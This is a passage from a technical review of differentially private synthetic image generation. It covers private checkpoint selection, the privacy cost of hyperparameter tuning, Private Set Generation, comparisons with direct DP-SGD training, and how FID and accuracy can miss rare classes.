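3. Generate 60,000 labelled images, train classifiers on them and save the checkpoints.
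4. Count how many validation images each checkpoint classifies correctly.
5. Add separate random noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε.
6. Keep the checkpoint with the highest noisy count, and discard the counts.
7. Measure that checkpoint's accuracy on the test set.

This selection method is called "report noisy max". If the noise on all the other checkpoints is held fixed, a checkpoint is chosen when its own noise exceeds some threshold. Adding one validation image raises each count by 0 or 1, so the threshold moves by at most 1. With Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, this changes the probability of exceeding the threshold by a factor of at most e^ε, as ε-differential privacy requires.

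This argument holds for any number of checkpoints, so comparing 150 uses no more of the privacy budget than comparing two. Lin and colleagues use this in their Sim-PE experiments to choose among all the epochs of three classifiers at once. The argument assumes that neighbouring data sets differ by one added or removed image. If they differ by a replaced image, one count can rise while another falls, and the same guarantee requires twice as much noise.

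The noise is small compared with the counts. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 1.4 images, and the largest of 150 draws is typically about five images, or 0.25% of the EuroSAT validation set. The noise can therefore change which checkpoint is chosen only when the best ones are almost equally good, so it has little effect on the accuracy of the chosen classifier.

The benchmark uses a privacy budget of ε to train the generator and another ε to choose the checkpoint, but the total is ε rather than 2ε because the two sets of private images do not overlap. A training image affects only the generator and what follows from it, and a validation image affects only the choice of checkpoint. By the parallel composition theorem, the overall budget is the larger of the two. Someone with photographs in both sets would not get the same ε guarantee, since both steps would use their data.

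### How much the protocol changes the results

Gong and colleagues compared the protocols across their seven private data sets. The table shows how much lower average accuracy was than when the classifier was chosen using the private test set.

| Protocol | Average drop, ε = 1 | Average drop, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic validation | 4.48 points | 3.00 points |
| Noisy private validation | 1.33 points | 1.12 points |

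Some drops were much larger than the averages. On EuroSAT, synthetic validation lowered DP-Kernel's accuracy by 21.2 points at ε = 1 and 24.9 points at ε = 10. DP-LoRA's accuracy fell even further on MNIST at ε = 1, from 76.6% to 25.8%. For many other combinations of method, dataset and ε, the change was less than one point.

DP-Kernel's drop is large enough to change its rank. On EuroSAT at ε = 1, it beats PE easily under two protocols and loses under the third:

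| Protocol | DP-Kernel | PE |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | 48.2% | 31.0% |
| Synthetic validation | 27.0% | 29.5% |
| Noisy private validation | 50.2% | 32.1% |

A classifier trained on DP-Kernel's images can evidently get about half of the real images right, but validation on synthetic images fails to select it. A plausible cause is that the images lack variety, since DP-Kernel's recall on EuroSAT is only 0.01 at ε = 10. If the images within each class are nearly alike, those held back for validation resemble those used for training. Many checkpoints would then score close to 100% in validation, and the scores would not show which of them works on real images.

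The 1.33-point average difference for noisy validation partly reflects ordinary variation between training runs. In the EuroSAT comparison, both generators score higher with noisy validation than with the private test set, and DP-LoRA's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 also rises, by 5.6 points. This would be impossible if both protocols chose from the same checkpoints, because choosing on the test set already picks the one with the highest test accuracy. The two sets of results must therefore come from different training runs. The rest of the difference probably arises because choosing on the test set favors checkpoints that score well there by chance, as the added noise is too small to explain it.

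Gong and colleagues conclude that noisy private validation evaluates usefulness better than synthetic validation does. This is true when measuring how good a classifier the images can produce, or when the owner of the private data trains the classifier. But an outside researcher who receives only the synthetic images can't use a private validation set, with or without noise. Accuracy with synthetic validation is more realistic for that researcher, and it might be as low as DP-Kernel's 27.0%.

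### The privacy cost of tuning the generator

Choosing a generator's settings by FID has the same privacy problem as choosing a checkpoint by test accuracy, because FID also depends on the private images. For CIFAR-10, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 private images and used the other 5,000 to compare settings by FID. One setting was how often training used each noise level, and adjusting it lowered FID from 11.6 to 9.8. For the lymph node images of Camelyon, they chose the settings with the lowest FID on the training data.

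Most papers leave this privacy loss out of ε. Gong and colleagues write that current methods, including that of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, do not account for it, and their own benchmark omits it too. To limit the effect, they kept the default settings from each method's published code. That avoids new tuning, but the original researchers may have tuned those defaults on some of the same data sets. Jiang and colleagues (2025) also exclude the loss, calling it small, as Dockhorn and colleagues had done earlier.

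Whether the privacy loss is small depends on which settings are tuned. Some affect only sampling, so changing them doesn't require retraining the generator. Dockhorn and colleagues compared 80 combinations of sampler settings for each greyscale image data set at ε = 1 and ε = 10. They could have used report noisy max on held-out private images to choose the most accurate combination, with a privacy loss that doesn't grow with the number of combinations.

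FID is harder to calculate privately because the limit on how much one image can change it is not as simple as for a count of correct answers. To choose a public data set for pretraining, *DP-LDMs* (2023) adds noise to the mean and covariance of the private images' features, then calculates FID from the noisy versions. If every feature vector has a length of at most 1, replacing one of n images moves the mean by at most 2/n, and this limit determines how much noise the mean needs.

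The noisy mean and covariance can then be compared with any number of public data sets without further privacy loss, because post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. In principle, they could also be used to score all 80 sampler settings. But the covariance matrix has millions of entries, and the noise needed to protect them might hide small differences between settings.

Tuning settings such as the learning rate uses more of the privacy budget, because each value requires a new round of private training. Under the simplest accounting, ten runs at ε = 1 use a total of ε = 10. *Duet* describes a way to limit this by dividing one budget among the trial runs and giving the final run a full budget of its own. But the best settings for a trial run with a tenth of the budget may not be the best for the final run. For example, Dockhorn and colleagues' best sampler settings for FID changed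 considerably with ε.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that the privacy loss from tuning can be much lower if only the best run is released, but the number of runs must be random. According to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), this loss grows very slowly with the number of runs if that number is drawn from a suitable distribution. Still, Papernot and Steinke found that ε may double or even triple once tuning is included, so a generator reported at ε = 1 might really have a guarantee of ε = 2 or 3.

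*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) examines whether releasing only a single run reveals less than the existing bound allows, and constructs a case in which the true privacy loss is almost as high as the bound. A much tighter bound would therefore need to rely on some special property of DP-SGD or whatever training method is used.

Tuning on public images adds no privacy loss, but the best settings without privacy noise can differ from the best settings with it. Papernot and Steinke cite earlier work in which private training changed even the best choice of activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer of a network. Trial runs on public data should therefore use DP-SGD with the same amount of noise as the final run.

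Tuning that isn't counted in the stated ε matters most when two generators have similar scores at the same ε. If one research group tried 80 settings against the private images and another used its defaults, the first has an advantage that can't be seen from FID or accuracy. Groups could make this visible by reporting how many settings they tried and which images they used to choose among them.

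## Synthetic images made only to train a classifier

The generators discussed so far are designed to reproduce the private images, and a classifier is trained on their output afterwards. *Private Set Generation with Discriminative Information* (Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, 2022) introduced a method, Private Set Generation (PSG), that makes images specifically for training a classifier. PSG adjusts the pixels of 100 or 200 images until training a classifier on them resembles training it on the private data. At ε = 10, a classifier trained on 200 of these images classified 95.6% of real MNIST digits correctly, although nothing in the method requires the images to look like digits.

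### How Private Set Generation works

If two training sets give the same gradient at every step, a network with the same starting weights will end up as the same classifier on either set. PSG tries to achieve this with a tiny synthetic set:

1. Fill the synthetic images with random noise and assign the same number to each class. Create a small CNN with random weights.
2. Draw 256 private images and compute a noisy average of the network's gradients on them, as in DP-SGD, with a clipping length of 0.1.
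3. Compute the same network's gradient on the synthetic images, and change their pixels so that this gradient points more nearly in the direction of the noisy one. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times.
4. Train the network briefly on the synthetic images alone, so that the next comparison happens at a later stage of training. Return to step 2.
5. After 10 or 20 of these rounds, start again with a new random network, so that the images don't depend on one set of starting weights.

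For each layer of the network, the mismatch that step 3 reduces is

Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ·bᵢ / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)),

where aᵢ is the part of the synthetic gradient belonging to the layer's i-th output unit, and bᵢ is the same part of the noisy private gradient. A unit's term is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. PSG adds up the mismatch over all layers.

PSG uses the private images only in step 2. DP-SGD would use the noisy gradient to update a classifier, while PSG uses it as a target when optimizing the pixels. With ten images per class at ε = 10, PSG uses 1,000 random networks and 100,000 noisy gradients. Every one of these gradients counts towards ε.

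### Accuracy from 200 images

The table compares PSG, at 20 images per class, with the best earlier generator that Chen and colleagues list. It also includes Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion model, DPDM, which appeared the same year as PSG and generated 60,000 images.

| Data set | ε | Best earlier generator | PSG | DPDM, tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 72.7% | 80.9% | 95.3% |
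| MNIST | 10 | 85.7% | 95.6% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 64.8% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 72.4% | 77.7% | 86.2% |

PSG beat the earlier generators by 5 to 10 points, but DPDM beat PSG in all four cases. Still, at ε = 10, 100 PSG digits trained a more accurate classifier than 100 real ones (94.9% against 93.6%). Increasing the set to 50 images per class lowered accuracy to 94.0% on MNIST and 71.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a sparser training signal for each image.

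Dataset distillation compresses a data set into a few informative examples, and private versions have improved a lot since 2022. Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* that PSG needs a fresh noisy gradient for every change to the pixels. Their method, Dosser, collects 10,000 noisy summaries of the private data, then reuses them for 200,000 updates. At ε = 1 with ten images per class, it reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 78.6% for PSG. Those 100 images matched the accuracy of DPDM's 60,000 at the same ε, although Dosser used a fifth of its privacy budget to train a DPDM that guided the distillation.

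### Accuracy without realism

Chen and colleagues say that PSG does not guarantee visual quality. Very different images can produce the same gradient, so the search often ends at images unlike any real one. They describe their CIFAR-10 images as noisy and visually uninformative, but a classifier trained on 200 of them correctly classified 42.6% of real photographs at ε = 10, about four times the rate of random guessing.

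The PSG paper reports no FID, and a meaningful one would be hard to compute. A covariance matrix estimated from 200 images has a rank of at most 199, while the Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, so the upward bias would be severe. One could still compare PSG's FID with that of 200 real images. FID would have ranked PSG's competitors differently than accuracy did. DP-MERF was the most accurate of them on MNIST at ε = 10, but Dockhorn and colleagues list its FID as 116.3, compared with 61.3 for GS-WGAN and 48.4 for DP-Sinkhorn.

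To test whether more realistic images would train a better classifier, Chen and colleagues kept the gradient-matching objective but produced the images with a DCGAN, a convolutional generator network. The gradients now adjusted the generator's weights instead of the pixels. This improved the images visibly, but usually lowered accuracy:

| Images per class | MNIST, free pixels | MNIST, DCGAN | Fashion-MNIST, free pixels | Fashion-MNIST, DCGAN |
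|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4% | 88.2% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 92.2% | 75.6% | 70.2% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 90.6% | 77.7% | 70.7% |

Realism itself may not have lowered accuracy, because the DCGAN version also learned more slowly, which is a disadvantage when every step uses some of the privacy budget. But the experiment shows that accuracy can't be used as a measure of realism, since the better-looking images had the lower accuracy in five of the six comparisons.

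PSG is an extreme case because it optimises almost exactly what downstream accuracy measures. Similarly, when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected images to minimise FID, FID fell without any obvious improvement in the images. But realism can also fall with little loss of accuracy in a method that does try to imitate the private images. In *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated CIFAR-10 images at several privacy budgets. In their examples, all ten pictures of boats were recognisable at ε = 8, but only three were at ε = 1. Classifier accuracy over the ten classes fell only from 90.6% to 89.7%.

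### Training a different classifier on the same images

If PSG's images are useful only for the network used to make them, accuracy should fall when a different type of network is trained on them. Chen and colleagues made the images with a small CNN (ConvNet in the table) and trained five other networks on them at ε = 10. The PSG columns show results for 20 images per class.

| Classifier | MNIST, PSG | MNIST, DP-MERF | Fashion-MNIST, PSG | Fashion-MNIST, DP-MERF | Fashion-MNIST, real images |
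|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 95.6% | 85.7% | 77.7% | 72.4% | 93.5% |
| VGG11 | 94.5% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 70.1% | 93.8% |
| ResNet18 | 94.1% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| LeNet | 93.0% | 87.2% | 68.0% | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 84.4% | 59.1% | 64.9% | 91.5% |
| MLP | 87.1% | 85.0% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 86.9% |

On MNIST, PSG's images transfer well to other networks, and PSG beats DP-MERF with every network. On Fashion-MNIST, PSG's images transfer much less well. Switching from the ConvNet to AlexNet lowers accuracy by 18.6 points with PSG's images but by only 2.0 with real ones. Switching to an MLP lowers PSG's accuracy by 15.5 points, while DP-MERF's rises slightly.

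Chen and colleagues treat the MLP as the only real failure and suggest that its result may "not be a bug, but a feature", because MLPs are also the weakest choice on real images. That doesn't explain AlexNet's poor result, since AlexNet does well on real clothing images. AlexNet's result also makes PSG only a rough guide for choosing a network. The best three networks are the same on PSG's images as on real ones, but ResNet18 ranks first of the three on real images and last on PSG's.

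Distilled images can transfer poorly even without privacy noise. *DIVER* (Xia, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they pick up patterns that suit one architecture and work worse on others. It passes the distilled images through a pretrained image generator, which restores recognisable content and improves transfer. Realism may therefore still help when the eventual classifier is unknown.

### A user who needs only one classifier

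Arguably, none of this matters to someone who wants a clothing classifier and has already chosen the network, because that person never looks at the images or trains an AlexNet. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that a perfect generator would be more widely useful than a small set of images, but that private training rarely gets close to one, so it's worth giving up that generality for higher accuracy now.

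A user who needs only one classifier doesn't need realistic images, or any synthetic images, because the owner of the private data could train that classifier with DP-SGD and release it. In Chen and colleagues' own tests at ε = 10, a ConvNet trained this way reached 96.5% accuracy on MNIST and 82.9% on Fashion-MNIST. The best results with PSG's synthetic images were 95.6% and 77.7%, so this user would lose about five percentage points on Fashion-MNIST by training on them.

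### Classifiers trained privately on real images

One would expect direct training to win in general. It can spend the whole privacy budget on the boundaries between classes, while a generator also has to learn what everything else in the images looks like. The published comparisons are less consistent:

| Data set | Source of synthetic images | Trained privately on real images | Trained on synthetic images |
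|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fine-tuned diffusion model | 96.6% (ε = 8) | 88.0% (ε = 10) |
| Camelyon17 | fine-tuned diffusion model | 90.5% (ε = 10) | 91.1% (ε = 10) |
| MNIST | diffusion model without public data | 99.1% (ε = 10) | 98.6% (ε = 10) |
| MNIST | DPDM | 96.4% (ε = 10) | 98.1% (ε = 10) |

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report the first three rows. On CIFAR-10, direct training is clearly more accurate, even though it uses a slightly stricter ε and the 88.0% already benefits from combining several classifiers. Pretraining on ImageNet probably explains much of this, because it leaves a classifier little to learn from the private images. The diffusion model must still learn to draw animals and vehicles in the style of CIFAR-10, and diffusion models need many more training steps than classifiers, even without differential privacy.

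Camelyon17's test images come from a hospital that contributed no training images. Each hospital stains tissue differently, so a classifier can easily learn the training hospitals' colours instead of the signs of cancer. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest that synthetic images reduce this kind of overfitting. That's plausible, but the advantage is only 0.6 points, which could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

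The two MNIST rows give opposite results. The main difference between them is the accuracy of the classifier trained privately on real images, which was 99.1% in one and 96.4% in the other. Dockhorn and colleagues trained their private classifiers with the same batch size, clipping and number of epochs as their diffusion model, settings that may not suit a CNN. They also tested logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters to add noise to, and private training directly on the real images was more accurate in all six combinations of data set and ε.

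The choice of classifier matters most at ε = 0.2. On MNIST, the privately trained CNN reached 69.9% accuracy, against 86.3% for the CNN trained on DPDM's images. But privately trained logistic regression reached 83.8%, which cuts the gap from 16.4 points to 2.5. On Fashion-MNIST, private logistic regression reached 74.8%, better than any of the three classifier types trained on DPDM's images. DPDM's advantage at strict privacy therefore comes largely from how badly DP-SGD trains this CNN. At ε = 10, DPDM stays ahead on both data sets even when each method uses its best classifier.

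More recent work mostly favours direct training:

- **CIFAR-10 with public data.** Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, report 94.7% at ε = 1 for a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, well above the 89.7% that Zhou and colleagues got from synthetic images at the same ε.
- **CIFAR-10 without public data.** *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still gives 81.4% as the best DP-SGD result, which is for ε = 8. At ε = 10, the best generator without public data in Gong and colleagues' benchmark reached 43.3%, and a version of Dosser without public data reached 61.1% with 500 images.
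- **CIFAR-100.** *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), which presents a private training algorithm, reports 83.6% at ε = 8 after pretraining on ImageNet.

The main exception is a method that releases synthetic feature vectors instead of images. Zhou and colleagues convert each private image to 768 CLIP features, fit a noisy mixture of Gaussians to each class, and draw new feature vectors from it. A small network trained on these vectors reached 97.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, just above the 96.6% from direct training, and 93.1% on Camelyon17 at ε = 10. Turning the vectors into images and training on those instead lowered the CIFAR-10 result to 90.6%. However, CLIP was trained on far more public data than the ImageNet classifier behind the 96.6%, so the 97.0% and 96.6% results aren't directly comparable.

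Private classifiers are also much weaker on medical images, the kind of data that most needs protection. Mokhtari and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. At ε = 1, their ImageNet-pretrained network scored 78.5% on chest X-rays and 69.3% on retinal photographs, compared with 87.6% and 83.6% without privacy. They did not test synthetic images, so their results don't show which approach would work better on medical images.

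### Reasons to release images anyway

The strongest reason to prefer synthetic images to a single classifier is that new classifiers can be trained on them without using more of the privacy budget, as training on the private data would. Zhou and colleagues add that model designers can use ordinary training code and inspect the data for problems. PSG's images allow unlimited training, but they are of little use for inspection and give unreliable results for networks unlike the one used to make them.

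Images can also be pooled, which is harder to do with classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested this with five parties that each held two of the ten MNIST or Fashion-MNIST classes. When the parties passed along one classifier and each trained it privately on its own images, the classifier lost accuracy on the classes it had learned earlier. When they passed along small sets of PSG images instead, the last party could train on all ten classes, and accuracy was generally higher than with DP-MERF's images. Poor transfer to other architectures did not matter because the parties had agreed on the network beforehand.

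## Rare classes that both scores can miss

Private Set Generation makes the same number of images for every class, and the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are nearly equal in size. Classes in hospital archives are rarely this balanced. A disease may appear in one scan in a hundred, and a private generator can fail to produce any images of it while FID and downstream accuracy hardly change. DP-SGD makes this failure more likely because clipping and noise reduce what a model learns from small groups more than what it learns from large ones.

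### What a missing class does to each score

Suppose one class makes up 1% of both the private images and the test images, and a generator never produces it. A classifier trained on the synthetic images will misclassify every test image from that class. If its accuracy on the other classes is unchanged, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, which is less than the average difference between two ways of choosing a checkpoint in the private benchmark. Losing one of ten equally common classes would be much easier to notice, because accuracy could not exceed 90%.

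FID can be even less sensitive. Take a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1 in the common images, and put the rare class 10 standard deviations away, with mean 10 and variance 1. All the real images together have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 1.99. The synthetic images, which lack the rare class, have mean 0 and variance 1, so

FID = 0.1² + (√1.99 − 1)² ≈ 0.01 + 0.17 = 0.18.

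If the missing class made up 10% of the images, the same calculation would give an FID of about 5.7, or 32 times as much. At 0.1%, it would give 0.0025. As the missing class gets smaller, FID therefore falls much faster than the class size, while the loss of accuracy falls in proportion to it.

A rare class may also be much closer to the other classes than ten standard deviations. A scan with a small tumour, for example, looks mostly like a healthy scan. At two standard deviations, losing a 1% class raises FID by less than 0.001. In practice FID combines 2,048 features, so the total rise could be larger if the class differs on many of them.

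The one-point limit on the drop in accuracy depends on the test set having the same mix of classes as the private data. If researchers make a digit rare in training but test on the standard MNIST images, accuracy could drop by up to ten points, because about a tenth of those images show that digit. A hospital testing on its own scans would see a drop of at most one point, because the rare class is just as rare in those scans.

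### Why clipping and noise hurt small groups

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. A small CNN classifier trained without privacy got 97% of test 8s right. With clipping alone or noise alone it got 93%, and with both (ε = 6.23) it got 77%. Accuracy on 2s fell only from 99% to 98%. In a test set with as few 8s as the training set, the 20-point drop on 8s would lower overall accuracy by about 0.2 points.

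Clipping removes an advantage that rare classes have in ordinary training. A model trained on few 8s keeps getting them wrong, and large errors produce long gradients. Early in training without clipping or noise, gradients had an average length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the other digits. The 8s were 0.9% of the images but supplied roughly 4% of the total gradient length. Clipping every gradient to a maximum length of 1 reduces the 8s' share to about 0.9%.

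The noise is the same size for every class, and here it had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, so their clipped gradients could add up to a length of at most 2 or 3, compared with about 28 for any other digit. In each step, the signal for the 8s was therefore at most about three times the noise, compared with up to 35 times for another digit.

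The long gradients of the 8s can outweigh noise alone, and with clipping alone, a weak but accurate signal builds up over many steps. When both were used, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the average gradient for the 8s, measured before clipping, rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, so the model was far from learning the digit. Training for longer did not close the gap, and larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. With only 50 training images of the digit, the model could not learn it at any ε below 10.

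Some of this follows from the privacy guarantee, whatever the training method. If δ = 0, removing a class of k images can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). For three images at ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.35, so the generator must produce almost the same distribution of images as it would if the class were not in the training data.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) often found less harm to rare classes. It reduced the number of cars in CIFAR-10 to 50%, 25% or 10% of the original and trained classifiers at ε = 8. At 50% and 25%, the private models classified as many cars correctly as non-private models with the same overall accuracy. They did much worse only at 10%, where cars make up about 1.1% of the training images. That is close to the share of 8s in the MNIST experiment, so the two results are compatible.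 Cars are also an easy class, and the paper found that the difficulty of a class affects how rare it must be before a gap appears.

DP-SGD can also affect a group more because it is hard to classify, even if it is not rare. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical study, attributes the unequal effect of DP-SGD to differences in the strength of each group's features, clipping, and imbalance. In medicine, some groups are harder to diagnose even without private training. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), which trained chest X-ray classifiers at ε below 1, notes that older patients more often have other illnesses and cooperate less during imaging, which lowers image quality.

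### Generators that change the size of a class

A generator can also produce too few images of a rare class, or none. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested this on four data sets, only one of which contains images:

| Data set | Type | Imbalance | Values of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | table | smaller class is 24% of records | 0.01 to 100 |
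| Texas (hospital stays) | table | smaller class is 19.5% of records | 0.01 to 100 |
| Purchases (shopping histories) | table | smallest of 20 classes is 1.5% the size of the largest | 0.1 and 10 |
| MNIST | images | 8s cut to 25% or 10% of the largest class | 0.5, 5 and 15 |

They also ran every test without privacy and, on Adult and Texas, varied the share of the less common sex from 1% to 50%. For each setting, they trained ten generators, drew ten synthetic data sets from each generator, and trained a logistic regression classifier on each data set.

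The three generators add noise in different ways and changed the class sizes differently:

- **PrivBayes** adds noise to counts of how often values occur together. It made class sizes more equal, probably because it replaces negative noisy counts with zero, which raises small counts on average.
- **DP-WGAN**, a GAN trained with DP-SGD, mostly preserved the class sizes on Adult and Texas when ε was above 0.1, but did less well on Purchases.
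- **PATE-GAN** divides the private data among several "teacher" networks, which vote on whether a sample is real. A student network learns from their noisy votes and guides the generator. On the tables, PATE-GAN usually made large classes larger and small ones smaller.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on the small groups, or gave more variable results for them, whether those groups had grown or shrunk in the synthetic data. PrivBayes could therefore produce many records for a small group that were still not good enough to learn from.

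MNIST images have too many pixels for PrivBayes, so Ganev and colleagues compared only the two GANs on that dataset. PATE-GAN was better overall. But when there were only a tenth as many 8s as images in the largest class, it generated no 8s at all, even without privacy, so noise can't have caused the failure. They suggest that the teachers never passed any 8s to the student as real. The 8s made up about 1.1% of the training images, so on a test set with the same mix, PATE-GAN could miss the whole class and still have the higher overall accuracy.

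When the class of 8s was a quarter the size of the largest class, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's images also did worse on some common digits, such as 2, 5 and 9. Ganev and colleagues think this happened because those digits look like 8s. That explanation is doubtful for the 2s, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose for comparison because 2 was the digit their classifier confused least with 8.

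Private Evolution does not use DP-SGD, but it can lose rare groups when it selects candidates. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) prove that both random selection and selection by rank can miss a constant fraction of well-separated clusters. If the private images form equal-sized clusters and the algorithm draws one candidate per cluster on average, random selection misses about 37% of the clusters in one round. Later rounds only make variations of the selected candidates, so a lost cluster may never come back.

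Running the method separately for each class prevents the loss of whole classes, but not of a rare type of tumour within the class "cancer". Drawing thousands of candidates per class makes accidental loss much less likely. McMillan and colleagues propose a selection rule that accounts for where the candidates lie. The rule improved recall in several tests on text, but its theoretical guarantee still requires each cluster to have a minimum size that grows with the square root of the number of private records.

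### Faces whose labels lose their meaning

Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) report per-group results for a private image generator in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*. They pretrained a latent diffusion model on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then fine-tuned it privately on CelebA or on FairFace, a collection labelled by race, gender and age. A classifier trained on the synthetic faces predicted 40 attributes on CelebA, such as smiling or wearing glasses, or the three demographic labels on FairFace.

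| Data set | Privacy | FID | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | none | 10.1 | 85.3% | 0.605 | 89.1% |
| CelebA | ε = 10 | 15.9 | 79.4% | 0.459 | 78.9% |
| CelebA | ε = 1 | 38.7 | 69.3% | 0.267 | 54.8% |
| FairFace | none | 12.2 | 59.3% | 0.581 | 87.2% |
| FairFace | ε = 10 | 31.2 | 34.4% | 0.309 | 59.5% |
| FairFace | ε = 1 | 62.4 | 27.9% | 0.251 | 51.4% |

At ε = 1 on CelebA, the AUC is 54.8%, which is close to guessing, even though accuracy is 69.3%. Most of the 40 attributes are absent from most faces, so a classifier can often be right by predicting "no". For an attribute found in 5% of faces, always predicting "no" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Macro-F1 reveals this problem better than accuracy. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and the macro average gives each attribute equal weight.

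The pretraining used no labels, so the model had to learn the link between labels and faces during private fine-tuning. At ε = 1 it probably generated recognisable faces that had little to do with their labels, like the toy example with shuffled labels.

Rarity explained only some of the loss in AUC. On FairFace at ε = 10, smaller groups tended to lose more, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the images and its relative loss of AUC. But people aged 20 to 29 and Latino-Hispanic people each made up more than 15% of the FairFace images, and both groups lost over 20% of their AUC. On CelebA there was no clear relationship at either ε, and the AUC for smiling, a common attribute, fell a great deal. Archbold and colleagues suggest that attributes visible in only a small part of the face withstand noise less well.

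The correlation on FairFace almost disappeared at ε = 1, where the average AUC was 51.4%. Performance had probably fallen almost to chance for most groups, so the drop in correlation does not mean that private training had become fairer.

### High precision with almost no recall

Of the thirteen generators in the private benchmark, DP-GAN has the highest precision on CIFAR-10 but a recall of only 0.01. FID combines these opposite results into one poor score.

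| Data set, ε = 10 | Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DP-GAN | 138.7 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DP-Kernel | 161.4 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 25.1% |
| CelebA | DP-GAN | 31.7 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 89.2% |
| CelebA | DP-LDM (SD) | 24.1 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 89.1% |

DP-GAN and DP-Kernel both generate poor CIFAR-10 images by FID and accuracy, but precision and recall show that they fail differently. Two thirds of DP-GAN's images lie close to a real one, but they cover only about 1% of the real images. Most of DP-Kernel's images aren't close to any real image. Gong and colleagues note that high precision does not give a good FID when recall is low. Even a generator that repeated one image whose features matched the mean of the real features would, by the FID formula, have an FID equal to the real features' total variance.

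CelebA is the more worrying case because neither FID nor accuracy looks badly wrong. DP-GAN and DP-LDM (SD) have almost the same accuracy, and their FIDs differ by less than eight points, but DP-GAN covers 5% of the real faces and DP-LDM (SD) covers 64%. A classifier evidently does not need much variety in its training images to learn to tell men from women. Someone who used the DP-GAN faces for any other purpose could be missing most of the collection.

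Overall recall still can't show whether a particular class is missing. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a recall of 0.01 means that DP-GAN covers at most 10% of any one class. It could have lost a few classes completely or lost variety in all of them. If a generator with a recall of 0.83 stopped producing a class that made up 1% of the images, its recall would fall only to about 0.82.

### Measures that could reveal a missing class

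Measuring each class separately solves the problem of averaging, but leaves few images for each measurement.

| Measure | If one of ten classes is missing and holds 1% of the images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each class | 0% for that class | Unstable with few test images |
| Balanced accuracy | At most 90% | Hides one class among many |
| FID for each class | Impossible to compute for that class | Strongly biased for small classes |
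| Recall for each class | 0 if no other images lie nearby | Depends on the features and the distance rule |
| Class counts | 0 for that class | Cannot detect wrong labels |

Accuracy for each class is the most direct check. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing how much accuracy each group loses when synthetic data replaces real data, which separates damage done by the generator from the difficulty of the class. But if a class has 40 test images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 6.3 points, so a measured drop of ten points could easily be chance.

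A small test group can give a misleading score. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), a study without privacy noise, estimated a classifier's AUC for rare demographic groups. The estimate from 51 real test images was 87.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 93%. The reference estimate from 211 images was 78.3%, below that interval.

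Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight, so a missing class lowers the score by the same amount whether it holds 1% or 30% of the images. With a hundred classes, though, that amount is at most one percentage point. Reporting the lowest class accuracy beside the average would help, although when many class accuracies are unstable, the lowest is partly due to chance.

**FID for each class** can detect poor images or lost variety within a class that the generator produces. But FID's sample-size bias makes small classes look worse, and the bias differs between classes even when they have the same number of images. Each score therefore needs a reference FID between two sets of real images of the same size, and a class of 500 images is barely large enough for two such sets.

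Recall for each class should compare real and synthetic images with the same label. Otherwise, a synthetic healthy scan could count as covering a similar real scan with a small tumour. This measure is also unstable for small classes, and Inception features may not capture the difference between the two scans.

Class counts use the least privacy budget to release. Each image affects only one count, so a single budget covers them all. With a budget of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 images, which is 3% of a class of 500 but 28% of a class of 50.

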